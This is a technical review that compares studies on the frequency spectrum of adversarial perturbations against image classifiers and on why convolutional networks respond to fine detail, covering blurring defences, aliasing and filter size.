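Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every image in a test set, took the Fourier transform of each perturbation, and averaged the strength at each frequency over the successful attacks. For a normally trained network, the average was about the same at every frequency. For an adversarially trained one, low frequencies dominated and the spectrum resembled that of a photograph. They don't name the dataset, but it was probably CIFAR-10, the only one for which they report other results from an adversarially trained network.

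In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call it a "common misconception" that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise. They attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller set of 64×64-pixel images). The perturbations were mostly at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies for the other two. Adversarial training shifted the CIFAR-10 perturbations towards low frequencies and concentrated the others in a narrower range. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequencies depend on the dataset. They also argue that the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defences led researchers to assume, wrongly, that the perturbations were high-frequency.

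### Other measurements of the perturbation

*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) describes the energy of PGD perturbations as nearly uniform across spatial frequencies, whereas the energy of clean images is concentrated at low frequencies. The paper measured this on 5,000 images from AAAC, a competition dataset, by summing the energy inside increasingly large squares of frequencies centered on zero. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

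"Uniform" can mean two things in such a measurement. It can mean that every wave has equal power, in which case the running total grows with the area of the square, as the number of waves does. It can also mean that the total grows linearly with the square's width, in which case the power of each wave falls as 1/f. Other studies avoid the ambiguity by averaging power over all waves of about the same frequency, as *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) does for 11 networks on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

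The frequencies that perturbations occupy depend on the network as well as the images. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged the Fourier spectra of perturbations for 2,000 test images, using ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. For normally trained networks, the spectra differed clearly between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. When they trained networks on low-pass-filtered images, the perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the square outline of the training filter was visible in the spectrum.

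In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) took the Fourier transform of 20-step PGD perturbations at 4/255 for full-size ImageNet photographs. The perturbations for their normally trained network, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of small patches, were less concentrated in high frequencies than those for their normally trained CIFAR-10 network. They were more concentrated in middle frequencies than those for the two other ImageNet models, an adversarially trained network and a classifier built on a diffusion model. The difference between the datasets is in the same direction as Maiya and colleagues found.

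Comparisons between image collections can't isolate what determines the perturbations' spectrum, because the collections differ in many ways. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) changed one property by reversing the order of the frequencies in CIFAR-10 images, so that broad shading became fine detail. It then adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 on the reversed images with L2 PGD. The spectrum of the perturbations also reversed, with nearly all the energy at high frequencies throughout training. This is good evidence that the training images help determine the spectrum, at least under adversarial training.

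The spectrum also depends on the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for a perturbation in the compressed representation of an image generator and decodes the result into pixels. Its perturbations have most of their energy near zero frequency, while those from gradient attacks on pixels have much more energy at high frequencies. The disputed flat and low-to-middle spectra all come from attacks on pixels.

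### Energy relative to the photograph

Yin and colleagues call a perturbation high-frequency if it has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do. A perturbation with a flat spectrum easily meets this definition, because the power of a photograph falls roughly as 1/f². Part of the dispute is therefore about what "high-frequency" means, since a perturbation can meet this definition and still have more energy at low frequencies than at high ones.

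Pei and colleagues measured perturbations on this relative scale. They attacked 512 ImageNet photographs with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, using five networks that included ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For each Fourier wave, they computed the percentage change in its amplitude and the change in its phase, which sets the wave's position. Both changes tended to increase steadily with frequency.

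A perturbation with a flat spectrum would produce the same trend. If a photograph's power falls as 1/f², its amplitude falls as 1/f, so a change of constant size is a larger percentage of it at higher frequencies. The phase shift can also grow, because adding a small wave of amplitude d to one of amplitude A shifts the phase by at most about d/A radians, and this limit rises as A shrinks. The results rule out a perturbation whose spectrum falls as steeply as the photograph's, but they don't distinguish a flat spectrum from one that falls less steeply than the photograph's.

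The table compares three artificial perturbations of a 224×224 image. The fourth and fifth columns give the energy that remains after the 5×5 Gaussian filter that Cha and colleagues used.

| Power of each wave | Energy at periods of 2 to 4 pixels | Rise in relative amplitude damage from 16-pixel to 2-pixel waves | Energy left after one pass | Energy left after seven passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
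| Equal at all frequencies | Three quarters | 8 times | 19% | 2.6% |
| Falls as 1/f | Half | 2.8 times | 38% | 14% |
| Falls as 1/f², like a photograph | A seventh | None | 78% | 60% |

The 1/f perturbation is strongest at the lowest frequencies, but its strength relative to the photograph rises with frequency. Seven passes of the blur remove 86% of its energy.

Other studies that place perturbations at middle and high frequencies also measure them relative to the image, so their results don't give the perturbation's own spectrum. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-50 and computed the relative change in each coefficient of the discrete cosine transform. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divided the Fourier amplitudes of attacked images by those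 of the originals, averaging over 1,000 images.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports results that are harder to reconcile with a flat spectrum. It used wavelets to split attacked and clean images into bands of finer and coarser detail, then compared them band by band. The tests covered ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four convolutional networks, and both FGSM and PGD attacks. Similarity fell most in what the paper describes as the high-frequency parts of the low-frequency bands. A flat perturbation should reduce similarity most in the finest band, where photographs have the least energy. The results therefore suggest that these perturbations have less energy at the highest frequencies than a flat spectrum would.

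### The gradient and the sign step

Yin and colleagues computed the spectrum of the finished perturbation, while Maiya and colleagues computed the spectrum of a gradient, the rate at which the network's highest score changes with each value of the perturbation. Maiya and colleagues treat the gradient's spectrum as proportional to the perturbation's. This is true for a single L2 step along that gradient, but an L∞ attack keeps only the gradient's signs, and they note that taking signs moves some low-frequency content to high frequencies.

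For example, if the gradient varies as a smooth wave with a period of 16 pixels, taking its signs produces stripes with sharp edges. About 81% of the energy stays at the 16-pixel period, and the rest moves to shorter periods. The change is larger when the gradient is less regular. If the gradient values follow a bell curve, about 64% of the sign pattern's energy follows the gradient, and the remaining 36%, introduced by taking signs, has a flatter spectrum. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring gradient values falls to 0.13 between their signs.

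The same network can therefore have a gradient concentrated in low-to-middle frequencies and an L∞ perturbation with a flatter spectrum. But the sign step can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that Maiya and colleagues found, because they measured gradients on both datasets and found the same pattern with an L2 attack.

For the classifier's answer, the gradient's spectrum matters more. In a linear model whose weights follow a bell curve, the by-product of the sign step is uncorrelated with the weights, so on average it doesn't shift the score. A blur that removes it reduces the perturbation's energy without weakening the attack. The share of the shift that survives the blur is

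Σ H(f) · P(f)

where H(f) is the factor by which the blur multiplies a wave, and P(f) is the share of the gradient's power at that frequency. A measured perturbation spectrum can therefore make a blur look more effective than it is.

The published gradient pictures show at which frequencies the gradient is larger but not by how much, so they don't give P(f). Maiya and colleagues displayed their averages with histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the colour scale whatever their size. A spectrum that fell by 5% from low to high frequencies would look much like one that fell a hundredfold.

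### Blocks of 8×8 pixels and image size

The two groups also used different transforms. Yin and colleagues transformed the whole image, while Maiya and colleagues applied the discrete cosine transform to blocks of 8×8 pixels, as JPEG does. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 coefficients in each block from 0 to 63 in a zigzag from coarse to fine, and call roughly the first half low-frequency.

This "low" half contains some very fine patterns. Pattern 28 in the standard zigzag order consists of stripes with a period of only 2.3 pixels, because the order places stripes in one direction before patterns that vary quickly in both. The slowest wave in a block has a period of 16 pixels, and slower variation ends up mostly in the block's average. A 16-pixel wave completes 14 cycles across a photograph 224 pixels wide, so a transform of the whole image can separate many slower waves that a block transform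 can't.

Frequency per pixel also differs from frequency per image. A pattern that repeats 16 times across a CIFAR-10 picture has a period of two pixels, the shortest possible. A pattern that repeats 16 times across a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph has a period of 14 pixels. If two networks responded to details of the same size relative to the object, attacks on them would look high-frequency on CIFAR-10 and low-frequency on ImageNet when measured per pixel.

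Maiya and colleagues tested whether image size explains the pattern by shrinking the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet pictures and training new networks on them. They report that the pattern remained, so image size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also report that the pattern appeared when they used VGG-16 instead of ResNet-18.

### Filtering the perturbation and leaving the photograph intact

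A perturbation's energy spectrum doesn't show which part of the perturbation changes the label. Filtering the attacked image doesn't settle this either, because the filter G changes the photograph as well as the perturbation. If accuracy stays low, the cause may be the remaining perturbation or the damage to the photograph. If accuracy rises, the filter may have removed the perturbation, or the change to the photograph may have moved an image close to the decision boundary back across it.

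Low-pass filtering can do a lot of damage to the photograph itself. When Huang and colleagues kept only the lowest 16×16 block of frequencies in clean CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 fell from 94.43% to 46.71%. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on low-pass-filtered PGD images from CIFAR-10 rose to a peak of about 40% as they let in higher frequencies, then fell to zero. The peak alone isn't enough to determine how much of the remaining error came from the attack.

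It is better to filter only the perturbation δ and add the result to the intact photograph, giving x + G(δ). Any loss of accuracy then comes from the part of the perturbation that remains. Adding δ − G(δ) instead tests the part that the filter removes. Maiya and colleagues object that whole-image filtering doesn't allow this reverse test, because removing low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object. Filtering only the perturbation answers that objection and removes the rival explanation based on fragility, because the filter leaves the photograph unchanged.

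Huang and colleagues tested PGD perturbations at 8/255 by keeping only a block of each perturbation's lowest or highest frequencies, gradually enlarging the block, and adding the result to the original image. For normally trained networks, accuracy fell almost to zero as the block grew, whether it started from the lowest or the highest frequencies, so both low and high frequencies can do harm.

On CIFAR-10, a block of high frequencies did more damage than an equally large block of low frequencies, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low frequencies did more. On Tiny ImageNet, they accounted for most of the damage. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so this reversal is further evidence that pixel count alone doesn't determine which frequencies do more damage.

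Chen and colleagues ran an equivalent test on CIFAR-10 by combining the low frequencies of the attacked image with the high frequencies of the original, which gives exactly x + G(δ). As they included more of the attacked image's frequencies, the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 fell gradually from its clean level to its level under attack. The gradual fall suggests that the harmful part of the perturbation covers a range of frequencies.

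Vision transformers were also tested, though only by filtering the whole image. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images as on clean ones, but transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Filtering removes the same detail from the clean and attacked photographs, so the gap suggests that the low-frequency part of the perturbation harms transformers more than convolutional networks.

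These experiments have limits. Two blocks with the same number of frequencies contain equal energy only if the spectrum is flat. A budget of 8/255 is large enough on these small images that either part of the perturbation may be enough to cause misclassification, so the tests can't assign a fixed share of the damage to each. Neither group filtered the perturbation alone on full-size ImageNet photographs, where most of the results on blurring come from.

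### CLIP's embeddings under a low-pass filter

The closest evidence for full-size photographs comes from Nie and colleagues, who took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and versions of them altered by Gaussian noise, PGD and AutoAttack. They filtered each whole image, removing more and more of the high frequencies, and used cosine similarity to measure how far its CLIP embedding moved from the unfiltered one.

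The embeddings of clean photographs changed slowly under filtering, and those of noisy photographs changed almost identically, even with noise of 4/255. The embeddings of attacked photographs changed abruptly when the filter removed middle and high frequencies, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Tests on 300 images from each of several other datasets showed the same separation. With one fixed filter, a randomly chosen PGD image ranked as more suspicious than a clean one by similarity score more than 95% of the time on each of 15 datasets.

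The noisy photographs serve as a control. Filtering removes most of their noise but hardly moves the embedding, because the noise had hardly moved it. The attack had moved the embedding a long way, and filtering undid at least part of the attack's effect. This shows that the filter removes something the attack depends on, not just added noise. The test removed only middle and high frequencies, so it doesn't show that the low-frequency part of the perturbation is harmless. Even when filtering changes the embedding a lot, the label may still be wrong. The plain filter restored only about half of B/16's clean accuracy on ImageNet.

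Nie and colleagues also report that roughly 90% of the energy of CLIP's loss gradient on ImageNet is at middle and high frequencies. This sounds like a strong preference, but most of the waves in an image are at those frequencies. They don't state where the low band ends. If it is a circle with a radius of 40 cycles per image, the radius of their usual filter, the low band would contain the following shares of the energy:

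| Image width | Measured for CLIP | Flat gradient | 1/f gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 9.8% to 11.0% | 10.0% | 31% |
| 336 pixels | 5.2% | 4.5% | 21% |

On this assumption, CLIP's gradient is almost flat. If the radius is instead 30, a band edge used in another experiment, then at 224 pixels a flat gradient would have 5.6% of its energy inside that radius and a 1/f gradient would have 23%. CLIP's gradient would then be weighted towards low frequencies, but much less than a 1/f gradient. In either case, a photograph would have far more of its energy in the low band, close to four fifths for a radius of 40.

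### The remaining disagreement

Most of the conflict comes from differences in definition. The same attack can have a nearly flat spectrum, cause damage that grows with frequency, and have 90% of its energy at middle and high frequencies. But Maiya and colleagues found different patterns for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even with the same transform, kind of gradient and architecture, so the pattern does depend on the dataset.

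It is less clear which property of the dataset matters. The reversed images in *Hold me tight!* suggest that it is the frequencies useful for telling the classes apart, and the contrast between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggests that the choice of classes may also matter.

The steepness of the ImageNet spectrum is also unsettled. Ilyas and colleagues' finding that neighbouring gradient values on ImageNet tend to agree implies some tilt towards low frequencies, as do the patterns from Maiya and colleagues. The spectrum of CLIP's gradient seems closer to flat. These results don't necessarily conflict, since CLIP was trained on a much broader collection of captioned images and has a different architecture from ResNet-18. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found that attacks restricted to low frequencies defeated ImageNet defences, and inferred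 that those defences depend on high-frequency perturbations. Their result shows that an attacker can choose low frequencies, but it doesn't show which frequencies an unrestricted attack produces.

### Blurring a low-to-middle perturbation

A low-to-middle spectrum on ImageNet is compatible with removal by blurring, because "low" in an 8×8 block includes much that a blur removes. Suppose the gradient has equal energy in some of the 64 coefficients and none in the others, with no relation between coefficients or neighbouring blocks. For an L2 attack that follows this gradient in the linear model, seven passes of the 5×5 Gaussian would leave:

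| Coefficients that contain the energy | Energy left | Shift in the score left | Largest attack undone, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 2.6% | 5% | 20 |
| The lowest 32 | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| The lowest 16 | 10% | 20% | 5 |

Even if the attack used only the lowest quarter of the coefficients, the blur would remove four fifths of its effect. The last column again does not include the damage to the photograph. Energy that extended smoothly across many blocks would also survive better than the table suggests, because its periods would be well above 16 pixels.

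These figures fit the partial recoveries on ImageNet. Repeated blurring restored much of ResNet-152's accuracy under PGD at 16/255. JPEG compression did not work well at that budget, and Maiya and colleagues doubt that either method works well on larger datasets. The recovery from blurring would be very unlikely if the harmful part of the perturbation consisted mainly of waves tens of pixels long. It doesn't show that the perturbation is high-frequency in absolute terms, because blurring would also remove most of a 1/f perturbation's energy.

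Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for an adversarially trained network have a spectrum like a photograph's. A linear filter therefore removes about the same share of the perturbation as of the photograph, so a blur strong enough to erase the perturbation would also erase much of the photograph.

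## Why image classifiers respond to fine detail

A faint high-frequency pattern can change a label only if the classifier responds to it. People recognise a lizard without such patterns. To explain why classifiers respond to them, researchers have looked at the training images, the small filters of convolutional networks, the layers that shrink the image, and the limit on the size of the perturbation.

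### Fine detail predicts the label

Yin and colleagues tested how much a network can learn from fine detail alone. They removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a ResNet-50 on what was left. The filtered pictures looked almost blank until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. The network still picked the correct label out of 1,000 for about half of them. With the opposite filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was just above 30%.

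A classifier can also do without most of this detail. In another test, the filter kept only the lowest 45×45 block of frequencies, about 4% of the total, so brightness varied no faster than once every ten pixels along a row or column. A ResNet-50 trained with this filter in front of it labelled 70.8% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The filter removes fine detail at least as thoroughly as the seven Gaussian passes that lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 15 points in the tests by Cha and colleagues. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss from blurring comes from a mismatch with the training images, and less from missing information.

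In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight images for which a ResNet-18 labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly, although the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original to a person. They selected these examples, so the pictures show that this can happen but not how often.

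Their training experiment seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' result, but the two tested networks differently. Yin and colleagues used the same filter in training and testing, while this experiment trained networks on filtered images and tested them on ordinary ones. Networks trained only on low-frequency parts reached 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on the cutoff. Networks trained only on high-frequency parts reached 9% to 20%, where guessing gives 10%, even though they fitted at least 94% of their training images. A network trained without low frequencies can make many errors on images that contain them, so the low accuracy doesn't show that high frequencies lack information about the label.

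Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly but labels its low-frequency part differently, even though the two look the same to a person. The network then can't be robust on that photograph at any perturbation budget larger than the distance between the two images. This is true, but that distance is usually large. In the earlier example of a typical 224×224 photograph, removing just the finest octave changed pixel values by about 19/255, so the argument doesn't explain why a change of 1/255 can be enough to change the label.

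### Sensitivity to single waves

Accuracy on filtered images shows what a network can learn from fine detail, but not how strongly an ordinary network responds to it. To measure the response, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to photographs:

x̃ = x + r · v · U

Here U is a wave with an L2 norm of 1, v sets its size, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Repeating this for many frequencies and plotting the classifier's error rate for each gives a Fourier heat map. On the full ImageNet validation set, with v at 15.7, a normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves cut its accuracy below 30%. With v at 24, a single wave could cut accuracy below 10%, though people could still recognise the objects.

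These waves are much larger than most adversarial perturbations. If v applies to each colour channel separately, as the description suggests, each value typically changes by about 18/255 at the smaller size and 27/255 at the larger.

The ImageNet map also stops well short of the finest detail. It covers only the lowest 63×63 frequencies, so its fastest horizontal wave has a period of about seven pixels, and one pass of the 5×5 Gaussian would leave roughly 85% of that wave. The map shows broad sensitivity that begins just above the lowest frequencies, but no evidence that classifiers are especially sensitive to the details a blur removes best. The CIFAR-10 map, which appears to cover all frequencies, shows high sensitivity everywhere except at the lowest ones.

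How strongly a ResNet-50 responds to fine detail depends partly on its training images. When Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet training images, the same architecture became less sensitive to the higher frequencies in the map and more sensitive to the lowest. Accuracy on photographs with Gaussian noise rose from 44.9% to 69.6%, while accuracy on foggy ones fell from 57.2% to 47.4%.

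### Small filters with shared weights

Architecture may make fine detail easier to learn. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small filters with the same weights everywhere in the image bias convolutional networks towards high frequencies.

They start from a result by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks, which compute only weighted sums of the pixels. Many settings of the weights may fit the training images equally well, and the architecture influences which of them training finds. If the filters are as wide as the image, training favours solutions with a small value of

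‖β̂‖_(2/L)

where β is the weight that the whole network gives to each pixel, β̂ is its Fourier transform, and L is the number of layers. Solutions that use few frequencies score low on this measure, especially in deep networks. It has no preference between high and low frequencies.

Ortega Caro and colleagues add the uncertainty principle, which limits how narrowly a pattern can be concentrated in both space and frequency. For a filter w, a region S of the image and a band Ω of frequencies, it gives

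‖w outside S‖ + ‖ŵ outside Ω‖ ≥ C · ‖w‖

where C depends only on S and Ω. If the whole filter fits inside S, the first term is zero, so some of the filter's energy must lie outside Ω. Taking Ω to be the low frequencies, their theorem states that concentrating each filter in a smaller area increases the share of high frequencies in β.

The proof shows that a small filter must respond to a broad range of frequencies, but not that those frequencies must be high. The inequality sets a minimum for the energy outside the band, and raising that minimum need not raise the actual amount. It also applies to any band of the same width, so if Ω is a band of high frequencies, some of the energy must be at low ones.

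The proof also fails when it extends the result from one filter to a stack of filters. It bounds the stack's low-frequency share of energy by multiplying the shares of the individual filters, but it doesn't account for how the total energy changes when filters combine. As a counterexample, the blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ has 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequencies on a long row of pixels. The proof would limit the share for two successive blurs to 85%, but the true figure is 98.5%.

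The experiments are stronger evidence for the idea. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. The smaller filters ended up with a larger share of energy at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

For each class, they also drew a random pattern within a ring of low, middle or high frequencies and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that learns these patterns can label the images almost perfectly. Without them, the linear networks reach only 35% to 41% accuracy. The table gives accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers.

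| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Filters as wide as the image, shared weights | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Fully connected layers | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

The fully connected network can represent any weighted sum of the pixels, including every one that the small filters can produce, but it missed the high-frequency signal because training led it to a different solution. Small filters with separate weights picked up only part of the signal, so small filter size alone wasn't enough. Depth also mattered, since the network with small shared filters reached only 53.60% on the high-frequency signal when it had one hidden layer. The signals had different strengths in the three bands, so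 readers can use the table to compare networks but not frequencies.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks on networks with small shared filters also produced perturbations with more high-frequency energy. On MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail, the architectures didn't differ in this way. The filters seem to make fine detail easier to learn, but only when the images contain useful detail.

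Vision transformers use few convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and stopped training a ResNet-18 at the same accuracy for comparison. Perturbations for the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18, and larger patches increased the difference. The layer that processes the patches still applies the same weights to each one, and giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further. Although these changes in architecture altered the perturbations' frequencies, PGD at 8/255 still fooled every network on at least 99.7% of images.

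Filter size also limits how much noise the first layer can average away. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that the noise energy passing through a suitable low-pass first layer falls at least as fast as 1/k² for filters k pixels wide. Doubling the width from 16 to 32 pixels therefore cuts that energy to a quarter or less. The result depends on the weights acting as a blur, which training doesn't guarantee.

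### Strided layers, pooling and aliasing

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second output in each direction, and a pooling layer replaces a small window with its largest or average value. If the layer hasn't removed the high frequencies first, shrinking turns them into low ones, an effect called aliasing.

The four-pixel row from earlier shows how. Keeping the first and third pixels of the original, 8, 8, 4, 4, gives 8, 4. Doing the same to the attacked row, 9, 7, 5, 3, gives 9, 5. The perturbation alternated between +1 and −1, but in the smaller row it has become a uniform increase of 1, which a later blur can't remove. In terms of frequencies, halving a row of n pixels gives

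X′(k) = ½ [X(k) + X(k + n/2)]

so two frequencies merge into one. In a two-dimensional image, four merge. Blurring before shrinking avoids the problem, because the filter ¼, ½, ¼ makes the two rows identical.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker can exploit this by choosing the changes at the pixels that survive and using the discarded pixels to hide the pattern. They tested the idea by building networks that reduce aliasing by blurring before shrinking and using a modified version of ReLU. Standard ReLU sets negative values to zero, which can create new high frequencies. The attacker knew about all the changes to the networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 under L∞ PGD with 20 steps.

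| Images | Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.63 | 11.73 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur at the input only | 90.80 | 29.66 | 3.97 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reduced aliasing throughout | 87.44 | 61.67 | 25.71 | 5.65 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 66.61 | 4.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blur at the input only | 64.33 | 4.19 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
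| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced aliasing throughout | 48.53 | 21.83 | 4.55 | 0.34 |

The gains are large at a perturbation size of 2/255 but small at 8/255, and clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet falls by 18 points. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reducing aliasing. On ResNet-50, blurring alone did much worse than blurring combined with the modified ReLU, which shifts values upwards so that at least 60% of them stay above zero. This shift changes the network in ways other than reducing aliasing.

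*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) compared the frequencies before and after each of the seven downsampling steps in an ordinary ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. About half of the resulting frequency components were aliased, and the share was almost the same for photographs the network labelled correctly and those it got wrong. Attacking the network with projected gradient descent (PGD) raised the share only slightly, and the paper concludes that aliasing doesn't seem to be the main weakness that attacks exploit.

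Their measure counts the components with a significant aliased part, regardless of how much that part affects the label. An attack could use existing aliasing without increasing the count, so the result is weak evidence against the aliasing explanation. It does show that aliasing alone doesn't ruin classification. In a separate test, a smaller network distinguished 400 wave frequencies with 99.2% accuracy, although more than half of its intermediate components were aliased. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the network recovers the lost information by comparing its many channels.

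Other work links aliasing to robustness less directly. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) found that aliasing increased when adversarial training with FGSM suddenly stopped producing robust networks. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) reports that a pooling method designed to avoid aliasing made networks more robust on both low- and high-resolution images, with similar or better clean accuracy. On ImageNet, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) found that blurring before shrinking improved accuracy and stability under common, non-adversarial distortions.

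### Grid patterns in the gradient

Strided layers also affect the gradient that an attacker follows. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces checkerboard patterns in classifier gradients to backpropagation through these layers. With a 3×3 filter and a stride of two, some pixels contribute to four outputs, some to two and some to one, in a repeating grid.

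A fine repeating pattern can appear in the gradient even when every pixel contributes equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2×2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, moved two pixels at a time. The filter multiplies each pixel by one weight, so the gradient of the summed output repeats those four values across the image. The uniform part of this gradient has a quarter of its energy. The rest is in waves that repeat every two pixels in at least one direction, which a blur greatly weakens.

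Max pooling has a similar effect because it sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window and gives the others zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among them. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet-50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. The same happened in an untrained network, so this part of the effect doesn't depend on the training images. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. VGG16 gave similar results.

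Muzellec and colleagues call these high frequencies noise because removing them hardly affected how well the gradient predicted small changes in the network's output. But the same frequencies may still help an attack. If an attacker takes a very small L2 step along the gradient, each frequency, including those in the grid pattern, raises the loss in proportion to its share of the gradient's energy. With larger steps, a different pixel may become the largest in its window, and the pattern may stop raising the loss. Muzellec and colleagues designed their method to explain a classifier's decisions, and they didn't test whether removing the pattern weakens an attack.

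### The limit on pixel changes

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* proposes that the size limit itself steers attackers towards high frequencies. Its argument uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and proves that

‖x − x′‖₁ ≥ |X₀ − X′₀|

where X₀ and X′₀ are the frequency-0 coefficients of the original and attacked images. A change at the lowest frequency thus forces the total pixel change to be at least as large. The paper infers that an attacker with a limited budget should change high frequencies instead.

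The inequality holds at every frequency. Each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation is a sum of the pixel changes multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so its magnitude can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes. In the four-pixel row, a uniform shift of +1 has an L1 norm of 4 and a frequency-0 coefficient of 4. Alternating +1 and −1 also has an L1 norm of 4 and gives a frequency-2 coefficient of 4, so both patterns need the same L1 norm to produce a coefficient of that size.

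For the L2 norm, Parseval's identity settles the matter. For an image with d values, it states that

Σ |δᵢ|² = (1/d) Σ |Δₖ|²

where Δ is the Fourier transform of the perturbation δ. A given amount of energy therefore uses the same L2 budget at any frequency. An L∞ limit doesn't favour high frequencies over low ones either, since a uniform shift and a checkerboard can both change every pixel by the full ε.

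In a linear model, the most effective perturbation of a given L2 size is proportional to the model's weights, so the weights determine its frequencies. Measured spectra are consistent with this, since adversarial training shifts perturbations towards low frequencies even though the type of size limit stays the same. The size limit allows the attacker to use fine detail that people barely notice, but gives no reason to prefer it.

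### Evidence from ImageNet and from small images

The evidence for these causes differs in how directly it applies to the ImageNet photographs used in most experiments on blurring.

| Proposed cause | Evidence on ImageNet | Evidence on smaller images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail predicts the label | About 50% accuracy from high frequencies alone | Individual CIFAR-10 images labelled correctly from their high frequencies |
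| Small shared filters favour high frequencies | No direct test | Hidden signals and perturbation spectra on CIFAR-10 |
| Strides and pooling add high frequencies to the gradient | Tests on ResNet-50 and VGG16, including untrained weights | Not needed for the ImageNet result |
| Aliasing helps attacks succeed | Aliasing is common but rises little under attack | Less aliasing improves robustness at small budgets |

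Even the ImageNet results are only a partial explanation. The high-pass experiment shows that images contain useful fine detail, and the gradient tests show that some layers amplify high frequencies, but neither measures how much of an attack's success depends on the effect it shows.

### Reliance on low frequencies and robustness

If fine detail makes classifiers vulnerable, a network that relies on low frequencies should be more robust. Wang and colleagues tried to produce one by smoothing the first-layer filters of a trained CIFAR-10 network, adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours. This acts much like blurring the image. At the strongest setting, accuracy under a PGD attack limited to 0.03 of the pixel range rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack. Its filters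 were also smoother than usual, but smoothness alone evidently didn't account for its robustness.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tested the connection between frequency reliance and robustness more thoroughly, using ResNet-18 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. It began with networks trained to classify images while matching brain activity recorded from people looking at photographs. Networks matched to later stages of the visual system were more robust. The study estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the share of PGD perturbation energy in that band, then compared these estimates with robustness across the networks.

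| Cycles per image | Period in pixels | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | Above 64 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 | −0.67 |
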